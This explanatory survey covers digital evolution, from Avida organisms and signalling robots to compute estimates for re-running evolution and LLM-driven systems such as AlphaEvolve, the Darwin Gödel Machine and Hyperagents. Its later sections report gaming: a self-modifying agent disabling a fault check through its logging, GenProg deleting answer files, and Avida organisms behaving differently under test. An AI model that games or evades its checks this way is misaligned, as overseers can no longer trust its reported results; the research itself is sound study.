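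Learning sometimes appeared abruptly. In one lineage, a single mutation made the organism store the current cue in memory after it recovered from a mistake. This turned error recovery into relearning and raised the score from 81 to 98 per cent in one generation. The organism's ancestors had carried code for storing a cue for many generations without benefiting from it. Someone watching only their behaviour would have had no warning that learning was one mutation away. Ferguson and Ofria (2023) have since used associative learning in Avida to study how earlier mutations make such a rare trait more likely.

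Learning was probably rare because error recovery already worked well. A short program that makes mistakes but runs quickly can reproduce faster than a longer, more accurate one. Relearning evolved about as often when the researchers cut each organism's memory from 26 numbers to two, so lack of memory was not the obstacle.

### Robots that signal, mislead and hide food

In both Avida experiments, each organism was alone on its trail. In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) evolved simulated robots that shared an arena, and later ran the evolved controllers in real robots. Ten robots searched for food and avoided poison. The food and poison both glowed red, and a robot could tell them apart only at close range. Each robot could also switch on a blue light that the others could see. At most eight robots fitted around the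 food, so a robot that attracted others to the food risked losing its place.

A small neural network controlled each robot, with ten inputs, three outputs and a connection from every input to every output. Evolution set the strengths of these 30 connections over 500 generations. How the robots used their lights depended on which robots they were grouped with and how the researchers chose parents.

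When each colony consisted of identical robots and the best colonies reproduced, useful signals evolved in all 20 runs. Robots lit up near the food in 12 runs and near the poison in eight. Signalling near the food worked better, with an average score of about 260 compared with 197 for signalling near the poison, but no population switched from one system to the other during the last 200 generations. A robot that changed its signal would have misled colony members that still responded in the old way, so any switch to the better system would have lowered the colony's score at first.

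When the colonies consisted of unrelated robots and the best individuals reproduced, robots tended to light up far from the food. Others were still attracted to blue light in 17 of 20 runs, and the colonies did worse than colonies whose lights the researchers had disabled. Floreano and colleagues suggest that blue light was at first a reliable clue to where the food was, because robots flashed at random and the successful ones gathered around the food. Once others had evolved to follow the light, a robot could benefit by shining it elsewhere.

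In *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) confirmed that random flashing reveals where the food is. They then let evolution control the lights. The robots soon flashed much less near food, and in the last ten generations 61.5 per cent never flashed there, though 11.2 per cent still had their lights on more than half the time they were near it. As light became a poorer guide to food, robots responded to it less. Concealment then brought less benefit, so selection for it weakened and it never became complete.

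The same conflict between individual and group interests appears in other robot swarms. *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots* (2025) describes robots that lower their own chances of survival to help others they share information with.

Competition between very simple robots was enough to produce false signals, which Floreano's team calls deceptive. A robot could send them without understanding what other robots believed. Its network turned the current sensor readings into movement and light, and its only memory was a trace of food or poison that lost half its strength every 0.7 seconds.

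### Comparison with animals and trained networks

These organisms are tiny by biological standards. The roundworm *C. elegans*, about a millimetre long, has roughly 7,500 connections between its nerve cells, 250 times as many as a signalling robot has. A fruit fly has about 100,000 nerve cells and a honeybee almost a million.

Experiments in which honeybees learned to follow visual cues through a maze inspired the trails in Avida. Like the bees, the best digital organisms learn which way a cue points. However, a bee must also recognise the cue by sight, control its flight and find its way home, while an Avida organism receives the cue as a number and turns by executing one instruction. On Dennett's tower, these organisms have reached the floor where individuals learn from experience, but they learn little more than one association.

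Trained neural networks such as AdA are far ahead of evolved programs, and the language models of 2026 do advanced intellectual work in many subjects. Newer evolved programs are still behind. The programs that Cicala and colleagues evolved in 2026 calculate polynomials, which is harder arithmetic than counting steps, but the task in each region never changes, so the programs don't need to learn.

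The comparison reflects the small scale of the experiments so far more than the limits of evolution. The Avida populations contained at most 3,600 organisms at a time, whereas the Earth supports something like 10¹⁹ insects. If evolution needs anything like that scale to produce a mind, the question is how much computing that would take.

### What it would cost to repeat evolution

*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) and *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) both estimate how many operations (single additions or multiplications) it would take to simulate every nervous system in the history of animal life. Both multiply the number of nervous systems alive at one time by the number of operations each performs per second and the number of seconds since nervous systems appeared.

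| | 2012 estimate, simple model of a nerve cell | 2020 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Nervous systems alive at one time | 10²⁵ nerve cells | 10²¹ animals |
| Operations per second for each | 10³ per cell | 10⁴ per animal |
| Operations per second for all | 10²⁸ | 10²⁵ |
| Duration | 1 billion years, or 3 × 10¹⁶ seconds | about 10¹⁶ seconds |
| Total operations | 3 × 10⁴⁴ | 10⁴¹ |

Shulman and Bostrom started with 10¹⁹ insects, assumed each had 10⁵ nerve cells, like a fruit fly, and multiplied by ten to allow for other animals. Cotra assumed that the average ancestor of humans was about as simple as a roundworm.

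The 2012 result depends heavily on how closely the computer must imitate a nerve cell. A very detailed model could need ten million times as many operations as the simple one, while a model that treats groups of cells together could need a thousandth as many. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that a computer would need to perform 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second to complete the whole simulation in a year. The low end seems to be an error, because their inputs give about 10³⁴. The fastest supercomputer of the time performed 10¹⁶ operations per second. Computers were then becoming ten times as powerful every 6.7 years, so a century at that rate would have raised this to about 10³¹.

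Cotra used her evolutionary figure as one of six possible guides to how much computing the methods of 2020 would need to train AI that could transform the economy. She thought it about 80 per cent likely that less than this would be enough, gave the figure itself a weight of about 10 per cent, and left the remaining 10 per cent for the possibility that more would be needed.

AI companies rarely publish the size of their largest training runs, but 10²⁸ operations is probably a generous figure for 2026. That is 100,000 times as many as DeepMind used in 2019 to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft. Cotra estimates that the nervous systems of Earth's animals performed 10²⁸ operations every 17 minutes. Repeating their whole history would take ten trillion training runs of that size.

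Both estimates are now mainly of historical interest as forecasts of AI, because developers found that training on human data takes much less computation. They still matter to anyone who hopes to evolve a mind from scratch.

Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, tried to set an upper limit by a different method, estimating how much computation living things could have done with the energy that the Earth receives from the Sun. The limit was 2 × 10⁴⁰ operations if living things computed as efficiently as the human body, and 6 × 10⁴⁰ if they computed as efficiently as the human brain. Both limits are slightly below Cotra's estimate, but they look too low for the full amount of sunlight. About 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts reach the Earth, enough to power almost 10¹⁶ brains at 20 watts each. At Cotra's figure of 10¹⁵ operations per second for a brain, these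 would perform about 10⁴⁷ operations in 10¹⁶ seconds. The agreement between the two limits and Cotra's estimate is therefore weak support for her estimate.

### What could lower the cost

An engineer would not need to repeat everything that evolution did. Shulman and Bostrom point out that much of natural selection acted on traits unrelated to intelligence, such as those involved in the contest between parasites and immune systems. Large brains also use energy and take time to mature, so selection often acted against them. An engineer could reward intelligence directly, set a series of gradually harder tests, and stop each test long before the end of an organism's natural life. Cotra adds that natural populations were probably far larger than an efficient search would need, and that which animals survived often depended on luck.

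Nobody knows how much computation these changes would save. Shulman and Bostrom say that it could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, where each order is a factor of ten. A saving of 5 orders would reduce Cotra's total to 10³⁶ operations, or a hundred million of the largest training runs, while a saving of 25 orders would let a laptop finish in a few hours. The estimates show that a direct copy of evolution is out of reach, but this range is too wide for them to be much help in judging an improved version.

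A better encoding could make the search smaller. The human genome holds about 750 million bytes of information, far too few to specify each of the brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ connections. Evolution therefore searched for compact instructions that grow a brain, instead of setting each connection separately as Floreano's team did in their robots. Cotra estimated that a search over something as compact as the genome would take about 3 × 10³³ operations, some 30 million times fewer than her evolutionary figure. She doubted that researchers could soon design such an encoding, because they would have to find out how genes build a brain or invent something equally efficient. It is also unclear whether existing training methods could search it.

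Learning within a lifetime makes a compact genome more powerful, since experience can supply what the genome leaves out. It also gives much faster feedback than evolution. *Machine Learned Learning Machines* (2017) notes that evolution gets feedback only through births and deaths, and that no other feedback existed until organisms could adapt during their lives. The paper uses a computational model to show how nervous systems that change with experience can evolve.

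Researchers could need far less computation than evolution used. At 10¹⁵ operations per second, a human brain performs about 10²⁴ operations in its first 32 years, and Cotra's evolutionary total is 10¹⁷ times larger. Her total includes the search that produced the brain, while the smaller figure covers only the education of a brain that can already learn. Once researchers have a good learning method, whether evolved or designed, they can reuse it without repeating the search. Evolution can also start from a trained language model, which avoids most of the computation needed to start from nothing but makes the result depend on human knowledge.

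### What could raise the cost

Both estimates count the computing that nervous systems did, but not the computing needed to simulate bodies, weather, food and everything else that made a nervous system useful. Ahuja and Schmidt set out to estimate how much computing the environment would need, but made so little progress that they turned to other criticisms of Cotra's figure.

The answer varies so much because it depends on how much computing the environment needs. Suppose the environment received as much as all the animals' nervous systems, which would only double the total computing. That would provide 20 billion operations per second for every square metre of the Earth's surface, but only 10,000 for the surroundings of each of the 10²¹ animals. If each animal's surroundings needed ten billion operations per second instead, the total would rise from 10⁴¹ to 10⁴⁷ operations.

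Shulman and Bostrom think the best environment for evolving intelligence is unlikely to be a close copy of nature. A world of abstract problems might work better and need very little computation. They accept that a simulation accurate down to the microscopic level would need an infeasible amount. Real robots would have accurate physics without any simulation, but they could not run faster than real time, so repeating the important stages of evolution might take millions of years.

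The experiments in Avida support their view that realism isn't essential, since learning evolved in a world made of numbered squares. They also show that a world that takes little computing power to run can easily be unsuitable for evolving learning. In one of the four environments, no population learned, though it took no more computing power than the other three and differed from them only in how its trails began. To evolve a mind, a researcher would have to find an environment that leads from each ability to the next, and no estimate of computing power includes that search.

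### Whether Earth was lucky

Pontes and colleagues know how rare relearning was because they could count the 882 populations in which it did not evolve, but nobody can count the planets where human-level intelligence did not evolve. It might evolve on most planets with life, or on one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, an example that Shulman and Bostrom use. Either way, anyone who asks how often it evolves lives on a planet where it did. Shulman and Bostrom call this an *observation selection effect*. If human-level intelligence rarely evolves, producing it by simulated evolution could take far more computation than either estimate, because a researcher might have to simulate many Earths before it evolved on one.

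The strength of the objection depends on how people should reason from their own existence. Under the *Self-Sampling Assumption*, they should reason as if they were picked at random from all observers. Every evolved observer finds that intelligence evolved on their planet, so finding this is not evidence that it evolves easily. Under the *Self-Indication Assumption*, people should also favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. If intelligence evolved on every living planet rather than on one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, there would be 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many planets with observers, so this assumption makes it almost certain that intelligence evolves easily. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some people will object to drawing such a strong factual conclusion from so little observation.

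People who accept only the Self-Sampling Assumption can still learn from traits that humans did not need in order to exist. Suppose it starts out equally likely that echolocation evolves on 1 per cent of planets like Earth or on all of them. Humans would exist in either case, so finding bats that echolocate makes the higher figure 100 times as likely as the lower one. The same reasoning applies to intelligence outside the human line.

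The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike animal with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved memory, visual communication and tool use. The lines that led to humans and to crows separated about 300 million years ago, and a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, without training, to pull a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line separated from ours about 100 million years ago, may be comparable to great apes in intelligence. The apes are weaker evidence because they share nearly all of their evolutionary history with humans.

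This convergence is good evidence that evolution can get from a simple nervous system to learning, memory and tool use without extraordinary luck. It is much weaker evidence about the rest of the route:

- All these animals inherited nerve cells from a common ancestor, and perhaps other useful features that nobody has noticed. Those features could have been very unlikely to evolve.
- An octopus or a crow may solve problems with a kind of brain that evolution could not extend to human level, much as a chess program cannot easily become a general intelligence.
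- No other line has reached human-level intelligence. This may be because the last stage is hard, or because the first species to reach it prevents others from following. Humans have already driven many species to extinction and occupied the niche for advanced tool users.

The time intelligence took to evolve on Earth is some evidence of how many unlikely steps it required. Suppose that intelligence requires *n* hard steps in order, each so unlikely that it would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing all of them within a time *t* is then proportional to *t*ⁿ. Earth may remain habitable for about 5.5 billion years in total, and intelligence appeared about 80 per cent of the way through, with about 1.1 billion years left. Among planets where intelligence evolves, the share on which it appears at least this early is 0.8ⁿ. That is 51 per cent for three hard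 steps, 21 per cent for seven, and about one in 70,000 for fifty.

Earth's history therefore probably did not include dozens of hard steps, but we cannot tell from the calculation how hard each one was. A single step that succeeds on one planet in a trillion would fit the timing just as well. If that step came before the first nervous systems, engineers could skip it by starting with artificial nerve cells. If it came later, evolving a mind could take up to a trillion times more computation than estimated.

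## Language models as mutation operators and agents that rewrite themselves

Since 2022, many researchers have used a language model as the mutation operator in digital evolution. The model reads a program and proposes a changed version, drawing on what it learned from human code. In some of the newest systems, an agent edits the code it runs on.

### Why random changes break code

Programming languages are brittle, like the machine code that Ray avoided in Tierra. If a mutation changes a variable's name in one place, the program refers to a variable that does not exist and stops with an error. *Satori-SWE* (2025), which describes a system that evolves repairs for faulty software, gives this as a reason to use a language model to produce the mutations.

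Many improvements also need several changes at once. Lehman, Jain and colleagues tested whether mutation could make such changes in *Evolution through Large Models* (2022). They took a short function that adds four bits and returns the remainder after division by two, and introduced up to five bugs: four wrong variable names and a division by three. Each mutation had to fix every bug in a single attempt. The success rate of random mutation fell exponentially with the number of bugs, and none of 100,000 attempts fixed all five. A language model with 300 million parameters, small even for 2022, could fix all five at once.

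If a random mutation has a 1 in 100 chance of fixing any one bug, and the fixes are independent, its chance of fixing five at once is one in ten billion. The language model's fixes are not independent, because a model that identifies the function's purpose can use that purpose to correct all four wrong names together. Its success rate dropped mainly when the team added the fifth bug, which was of a different kind.

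The model had learned from code changes on GitHub, a code-sharing website, and the short messages in which programmers described each change. To mutate a program, the team gave it to the model with a message such as "Small change to make_walker function".

Language models also produce broken programs. In *Language Model Crossover* (2023), a model with six billion parameters was given several parent programs and generated a new one in the same style. Only about 30 per cent of the offspring worked, but that is enough for evolution because selection discards the failures.

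### From walking robots to FunSearch

The main experiment in *Evolution through Large Models* evolved Python programs that build two-dimensional walking robots. The language model's training data contained no such programs. The team started from one mediocre design written by hand and used MAP-Elites to collect hundreds of thousands of programs whose robots could walk. They then trained another model on this collection, which learned to design a robot for a given terrain.

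Lehman and colleagues argue that neither the model nor evolution could have done this alone. The model was trained on how people change code but not on these robots, and random mutation would have broken nearly every program. Selection kept the changes that worked, which moved the search towards designs absent from the training data.

FunSearch, which Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Nature* in January 2024, applied the method to open problems in mathematics. One was to find the largest possible cap set, which is a set of points on a grid with three positions along each axis, chosen so that no three points lie on a line, where lines may wrap around the edges. FunSearch evolved a short function that ranks the points, and a fixed program written by people added them in that order, skipping any that would complete a line. In eight dimensions it found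 a cap set of 512 points, while the largest known before had 496.

### AlphaEvolve

FunSearch evolved single functions. Its successor evolves longer programs in any programming language, and Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced it in May of that year. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how it works. A person supplies instructions, a first program and an evaluator, which is a program that runs each candidate and scores it. AlphaEvolve then repeats a loop:

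1. It picks earlier programs from an archive and puts them into a prompt.
2. Language models read the prompt and propose changes to the code.
3. The evaluator runs the new programs and scores them.
4. The best working programs join the archive, which keeps different kinds of program as well as high-scoring ones.

The evaluator makes the results trustworthy, since a program's score does not rise when the model's output wrongly describes it as improved. Needing an evaluator also limits AlphaEvolve to problems for which someone can write one.

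The best-known result concerns multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. The school method for two 2 × 2 matrices takes eight multiplications. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven, and applying his method twice multiplies 4 × 4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that this general method remained the record for over half a century, until AlphaEvolve found one with 48 for matrices of complex numbers. The saving compounds when a program repeatedly divides a large matrix into 4 × 4 arrangements of smaller blocks. The work for an n × n matrix then grows as n^2.792 instead of n^2.807.

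*Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) builds on this result. It gives a version with 48 multiplications that works in any number system where halving is possible, and reduces the number of additions it needs. In Hughes and colleagues' terms, AlphaEvolve's method was new to mathematicians and something they could learn from.

Most of AlphaEvolve's results are less dramatic. It matched the best known solution for 75 per cent of 50 open problems and improved on it for 20 per cent, according to Wikiless, a mirror of Wikipedia that credits the figures to Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that Google now uses algorithms from such searches in critical parts of its infrastructure.

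The people who set up a search also contribute more than is apparent from the loop alone. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months finding out which constraints and scores would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

Other teams have built open versions. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports matching or beating AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems.

### What the searches change

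A rising score is not enough to tell whether a search found a new idea or adjusted the numbers in an old one. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 runs of four open systems on 16 problems in mathematics and competitive programming. Each run had 100 steps, and five language models did the mutating.

The most common kind of edit was tuning, such as changing a step size from 0.1 to 0.05. Edits that changed the structure of an algorithm were rarer but had about 1.5 times the usual odds of raising the score. In a typical run, about 30 per cent of the lines the model added were exact copies of lines the same lineage had deleted.

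The team then took programs from the middle of runs on mathematical problems and tuned the numbers in them with a standard method, allowing 24 trials for each. In 13 of 15 comparisons, the tuned program matched or beat the best program from the whole run. In one case, the run reached a score of 0.521, while a tuned intermediate program scored 0.886. The later part of these runs therefore added little beyond what ordinary tuning could achieve.

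Pelleriti and colleagues also took 36 prompts that had each led to a new record during a run, and gave each one to a language model ten more times. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but its new programs typically scored about three quarters as high as the original. So the breakthroughs were partly repeatable, though nobody could have predicted the exact code.

They also cite *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026), in which simple methods matched elaborate evolutionary ones. These findings weaken the case that evolution itself produces the gains, but they are less informative about longer searches such as those at Google DeepMind, which have more time to find rare structural changes.

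### One cycle of the Darwin Gödel Machine

AlphaEvolve improves programs that people give it, while its own code stays the same. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, made the agent itself the program that evolves. A coding agent of this kind is an ordinary Python program wrapped around a language model. It tells the model what to do, gives it tools and acts on its replies. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing files and overwriting them. Each cycle has four steps:

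1. **Choose a parent.** The system picks an agent from the archive. Agents with high scores and few offspring have the best chance, but every agent has some chance.
2. **Let it edit its own code.** A language model reads the records of the parent's earlier tests and proposes a new feature. The parent then adds the feature to a copy of its own code.
3. **Test the offspring.** The new agent attempts ten programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the most promising agents go on to a larger set.
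4. **Archive it.** Every offspring that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The language model's weights never change, so all improvement comes from changes to the code around it. Zhang and colleagues reason that an agent that is better at coding should also be better at modifying itself, because self-modification is a coding task.

After 80 cycles, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test that uses real problems from open-source software. The first agent had solved 20 per cent. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the success rate rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent.

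The best agents could view part of a file and replace a single passage instead of overwriting the whole file. They also made several attempts at a task, used a language model to choose the best one, and took earlier failures into account. Human programmers already built such features into their own coding agents, so the search mostly rediscovered good practice.

### Controls without self-modification or an archive

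The team repeated the experiment with parts of the system switched off. The scores below come from subsets of the two tests.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The first agent makes all the edits | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

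In the third row, the offspring still improved but never did the editing themselves. This version gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system, so self-modification accounts for about a third of the gain. The archive mattered more, because without it one bad edit weakened every later agent and the system barely improved. Performance dropped twice along the line of descent to the best SWE-bench agent. These drops resemble the harmful mutations in the lineage that evolved EQU in Avida.

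The improvements partly carried over to other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19 per cent of tasks, while the agent that had evolved on SWE-bench with an older model solved 59.5 per cent. The agent that had evolved on Polyglot gained only about one percentage point with either of two other models.

Several later systems vary the design. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its tools while it works on a task. The Huxley-Gödel Machine evaluates an agent by how well its descendants perform. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that the system does this because an agent that does well on a test does not necessarily produce descendants that do well.

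### A perfect score without doing the task

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the system to correct a fault in the language model, which sometimes reported using a tool when it had not. An automatic check searched each agent's records for signs of this fault and awarded a maximum of two points. One agent scored 1.67 by reducing the fault. Another scored the full two points after only two modifications, without correcting the fault. It had changed how it kept its records, so the check could no longer detect the fault.

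The team had hidden the check's code from the agents, and found that such cases were more frequent when the agents could see it. The system keeps whatever scores well, and it can be easier to find a change that disables a measurement than one that solves the problem, so this can happen without any intention to cheat.

### Proof and testing

The system takes half its name from the Gödel machine, a program proposed by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber in 2003 that can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that looks for improvements. It may make a change only after finding a mathematical proof that making it now gives a higher expected success at its given goal than leaving the program alone and continuing to search.

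Nobody has built a practical Gödel machine, because proving that a self-modification will help is out of reach for realistic programs. Zhang and colleagues give the example of adding a testing tool to a coding agent, which sounds useful but may confuse the agent's language model. The effect depends on how the model was trained and on the task, so no one can derive it from the code.

The Darwin Gödel Machine tests changes to its agents instead of requiring proof beforehand that they will help. This makes self-modification practical, but a test shows only how an agent did on certain tasks, and only after the change has been made. A Gödel machine would never accept a change expected to do harm, while the Darwin Gödel Machine keeps weaker agents in an archive in case they lead to better ones.

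### Hyperagents

The Darwin Gödel Machine still relies on a fixed step, which people wrote for coding, that examines an agent's failures and identifies what to improve. An agent that became better at writing poetry would not necessarily become better at editing its own code. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore makes the improvement procedure part of the program that evolves. A *hyperagent* contains a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which edits both the task agent and itself.

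The team ran each version five times for 100 cycles on two tasks together. One was to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper. The other was to write a reward function to train a simulated four-legged robot. The table gives median scores on new test tasks.

| Version | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.00 | 0.00 |
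| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand to each task | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Hyperagents | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.00 | 0.12 |

The zeros for paper decisions make the gain look larger than it was, because the first agent failed by not giving its answers in the required format. Random guesses in that format would score about 0.5, and an existing reviewing agent written by people scored 0.63. The hyperagents' lead over the version adapted by hand was not statistically significant, but they achieved their result without manual adaptation.

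To test whether the meta agents had learned something general, the team moved them to an unfamiliar task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. Each meta agent could produce 50 new task agents but could not edit itself. The original meta agent typically made no progress. Meta agents from the earlier runs raised the score from 0 to 0.62, even when the team transferred nothing else.

These meta agents had added a memory for conclusions and plans, and code that recorded scores over time. According to one memory entry, the generation 55 agent was accurate but rejected too many papers, the generation 64 agent was better balanced, and the next version should combine their strengths.

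The advantage was mainly a head start. When the meta agents could keep editing themselves for 200 cycles, those from earlier runs reached 0.64 and those that started from scratch reached 0.61, a difference that could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues say their results do not establish unlimited or self-accelerating improvement.

### An agent that designs optimisers

*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (Yu, Gong and colleagues, September 2026) used a similar pair of agents to design optimisers, programs that search for the best solution to a numerical problem. In these optimisers, a neural network learns to steer the search. The task agent edits the optimiser's code, and the hyper agent edits the instructions of both agents.

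After each edit, the computer trains the new optimiser briefly and measures how much of the possible improvement it achieves:

score = (f₀ − f_T) / (f₀ − f*)

Here f₀ is the starting value, f_T is the best value found and f* is the best possible value, where lower is better. An optimiser that starts at 100 and reaches 20 on a problem whose minimum is 0 scores 0.8.

One hundred cycles from a simple template produced optimisers that beat the best human designs on three kinds of problem. Yu and colleagues describe the results as leaps of 121.7, 114.7 and 104.3 per cent. A good human design leaves little room for a score to double, so these figures are probably the new scores as percentages of the old ones, which would mean gains of about 22, 15 and 4 per cent.

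### Programs that fight each other

All these systems optimize a fixed score. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) instead scores programs by how they perform against opponents. It uses Core War, a 1984 programming game in which programs called warriors share a memory of about 8,000 cells and try to crash one another. A warrior can overwrite an opponent's code, copy itself elsewhere or scan the memory for enemies. At each moment of a battle, the survivors divide a fixed number of points, so a warrior gains by staying alive and by eliminating others.

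The team first used a small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, as the mutation operator to evolve a separate warrior against each of 294 warriors written by people. The model's first attempts beat 1.7 per cent of the human warriors on average. After evolution, 96.3 per cent of the human warriors lost to or tied with at least one of the new warriors. But the new warriors were specialists, and each one beat or tied with only 27.9 per cent on average.

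In the full version, every round evolves a new warrior to defeat all the winners of earlier rounds. The name comes from the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to keep running to stay in the same place. The team ran this from 96 different starting warriors. Over the rounds, the new warriors did better against human-written opponents they had never faced, and one beat 80 per cent of them.

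Warriors from separate runs also became more alike in how they fared against different opponents, while their code remained as varied as before. The trend was weak and visible only across many runs. Kumar and colleagues compare this convergence to the separate evolution of eyes in insects and mammals. A simple statistical model that estimated a warrior's performance from its code explained 46 per cent of the variation in performance.

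The code differed from run to run, but the behaviour drifted in a common direction, so competition did not make these results less predictable in every respect. The behaviour may have drifted this way partly because each new warrior joins a growing list of opponents, and so changes the overall challenge less than the one before.

### Recombination and novelty

Sceptics hold that a model trained on human text can only recombine human ideas, so people could foresee what it produces. Several of these results support that view. The Darwin Gödel Machine and the hyperagents produced file editors, score records and notes, which any experienced engineer might have suggested. Much of what Pelleriti and colleagues observed was tuning and the return of deleted lines.

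However, recombination can produce results that nobody foresees. Every program in Avida recombines 26 instructions, and nobody foresaw the 23 programs that performed EQU. Predictability depends on how many combinations exist and whether anyone can tell the good ones from the bad without testing them. A language model mostly generates combinations that resemble human code, so its results are easier to guess than those of random mutation, but selection can still lead to programs very different from the starting point.

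The other side points to verified results that no person had found. These include the cap set of 512 points, the method with 48 multiplications and the record grids in *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026). The Zarankiewicz problem is to find how many 1s a grid of 0s and 1s can hold without containing a forbidden pattern. These results show that such systems do more than repeat what people have written. But in each case people had posed the question and knew what a better answer would look like. For example, a mathematician could have said in 2024 that someone might find a method with 48 multiplications. The results are therefore novelty within a model, in Banzhaf's sense.

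AlphaEvolve's contribution to multiplying very large matrices also stayed close to human ideas. In August 2026, *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) lowered the best known exponent for multiplying n × n matrices, the power of n in the number of operations, to 2.371177. AlphaEvolve helped improve a numerical search within an existing human method, and the paper concluded that larger gains would probably need new mathematical ideas.

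None of these evolutionary systems has yet produced a kind of result that nobody had thought to ask for, and their design gives them little opportunity to do so.

### What stays fixed

In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) gave six language-model agents internet access and a monthly budget, and treated running out of money as death. The agents had no assigned task. A language model assessed their experiences in words instead of giving a score, and each agent rewrote the files that defined its identity and guided its actions in the next session.

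Over about twelve weeks the agents developed distinct habits, and one earned some money. But people created the agents' accounts, repaired faults and added software the agents asked for, so it is hard to tell how much the agents achieved on their own.

| System | What can change | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | The programs in the archive | Model weights, problem, evaluator |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's code | Model weights, benchmark, choice of parents, the step that proposes features |
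| Hyperagents | The agent's code and its improvement procedure | Model weights, tasks, scoring, choice of parents |
| Hyper Algorithm Design Agent | The optimiser's code and both agents' instructions | Model weights, test problems, scoring, choice of parents |
| Digital Red Queen | The warriors, and so the opponents | Model weights, rules of the game, scoring formula |
| OpenLife | The agents' memories and guiding files, and the software around them | Model weights |

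The fixed scoring limits these systems most. However much a hyperagent rewrites itself, selection favours versions that do better on the tasks people chose. An ability that does not help with those tasks can survive only as a side effect. *Hyperagents* keeps the choice of parents and the scoring fixed, partly for safety, but preliminary experiments suggest that agents could also improve how the system chooses parents. The paper also proposes letting the tasks evolve along with the agents, as POET does with its terrains.

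Fixed model weights are a weaker limit, because people can replace the model. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench solved more tasks with a newer model, without further evolution. The weights can also change during a search. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* contrasts AlphaEvolve with TTT-Discover, which adapts a model's weights to the problem at hand. Zhang and colleagues envision agents that rewrite their own training code and train a new model, but they left this for later because of the cost.

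## Why evolved solutions surprise their designers

One agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine earned a perfect score by disabling the check for a fault instead of correcting the fault. Researchers in digital evolution had told each other similar stories for decades, but mostly in conversation, because papers usually describe only the experiment that finally worked. Lehman and colleagues therefore asked for first-hand accounts on the field's mailing lists. They received 90 and published 32, sorted into four groups: scores that did not measure what the experimenter wanted, bugs that evolution exploited, valid solutions that exceeded expectations, and resemblances to living things.

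### Scores that miss the intent

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks. He wanted them to walk, so he scored each one by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. The creatures became tall and rigid and fell over instead, some with a somersault that carried them further. When a rigid tower 10 metres tall topples, its midpoint moves about 5 metres sideways, so it averages half a metre per second without taking a step. A taller body is easier to evolve than a set of coordinated legs. To stop rewarding falls, Sims let each creature settle before measuring its speed.

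Closing one loophole in a scoring rule can open another. When Peter Krcah evolved creatures to jump, he first scored the greatest height that a creature's centre of gravity reached, and some creatures evolved into tall towers that scored well without moving. He then scored how far the block that started lowest rose above the ground. This time evolution produced a creature that still could not jump, with a heavy head on a long thin pole. It kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air and made its score nearly ten times better.

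GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software, scores each program by the number of tests it passes. MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried it on a sorting program that sometimes failed, with tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list every time, which passed because an empty list has nothing out of order. The people who wrote the tests had not thought to rule this out, because no human programmer would offer it as a repair.

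A single program of this kind can ruin a whole run. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a program with an inflated score can dominate the choice of parents, which spreads its trick through the population. In another GenProg experiment, one program deleted the files that held the correct answers, and the scoring code then gave perfect scores to that program and all its peers.

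In an Avida experiment by Charles Ofria, organisms evolved to stop reproducing when they received the inputs used in his test environment, so the test did not detect that they reproduced faster elsewhere.

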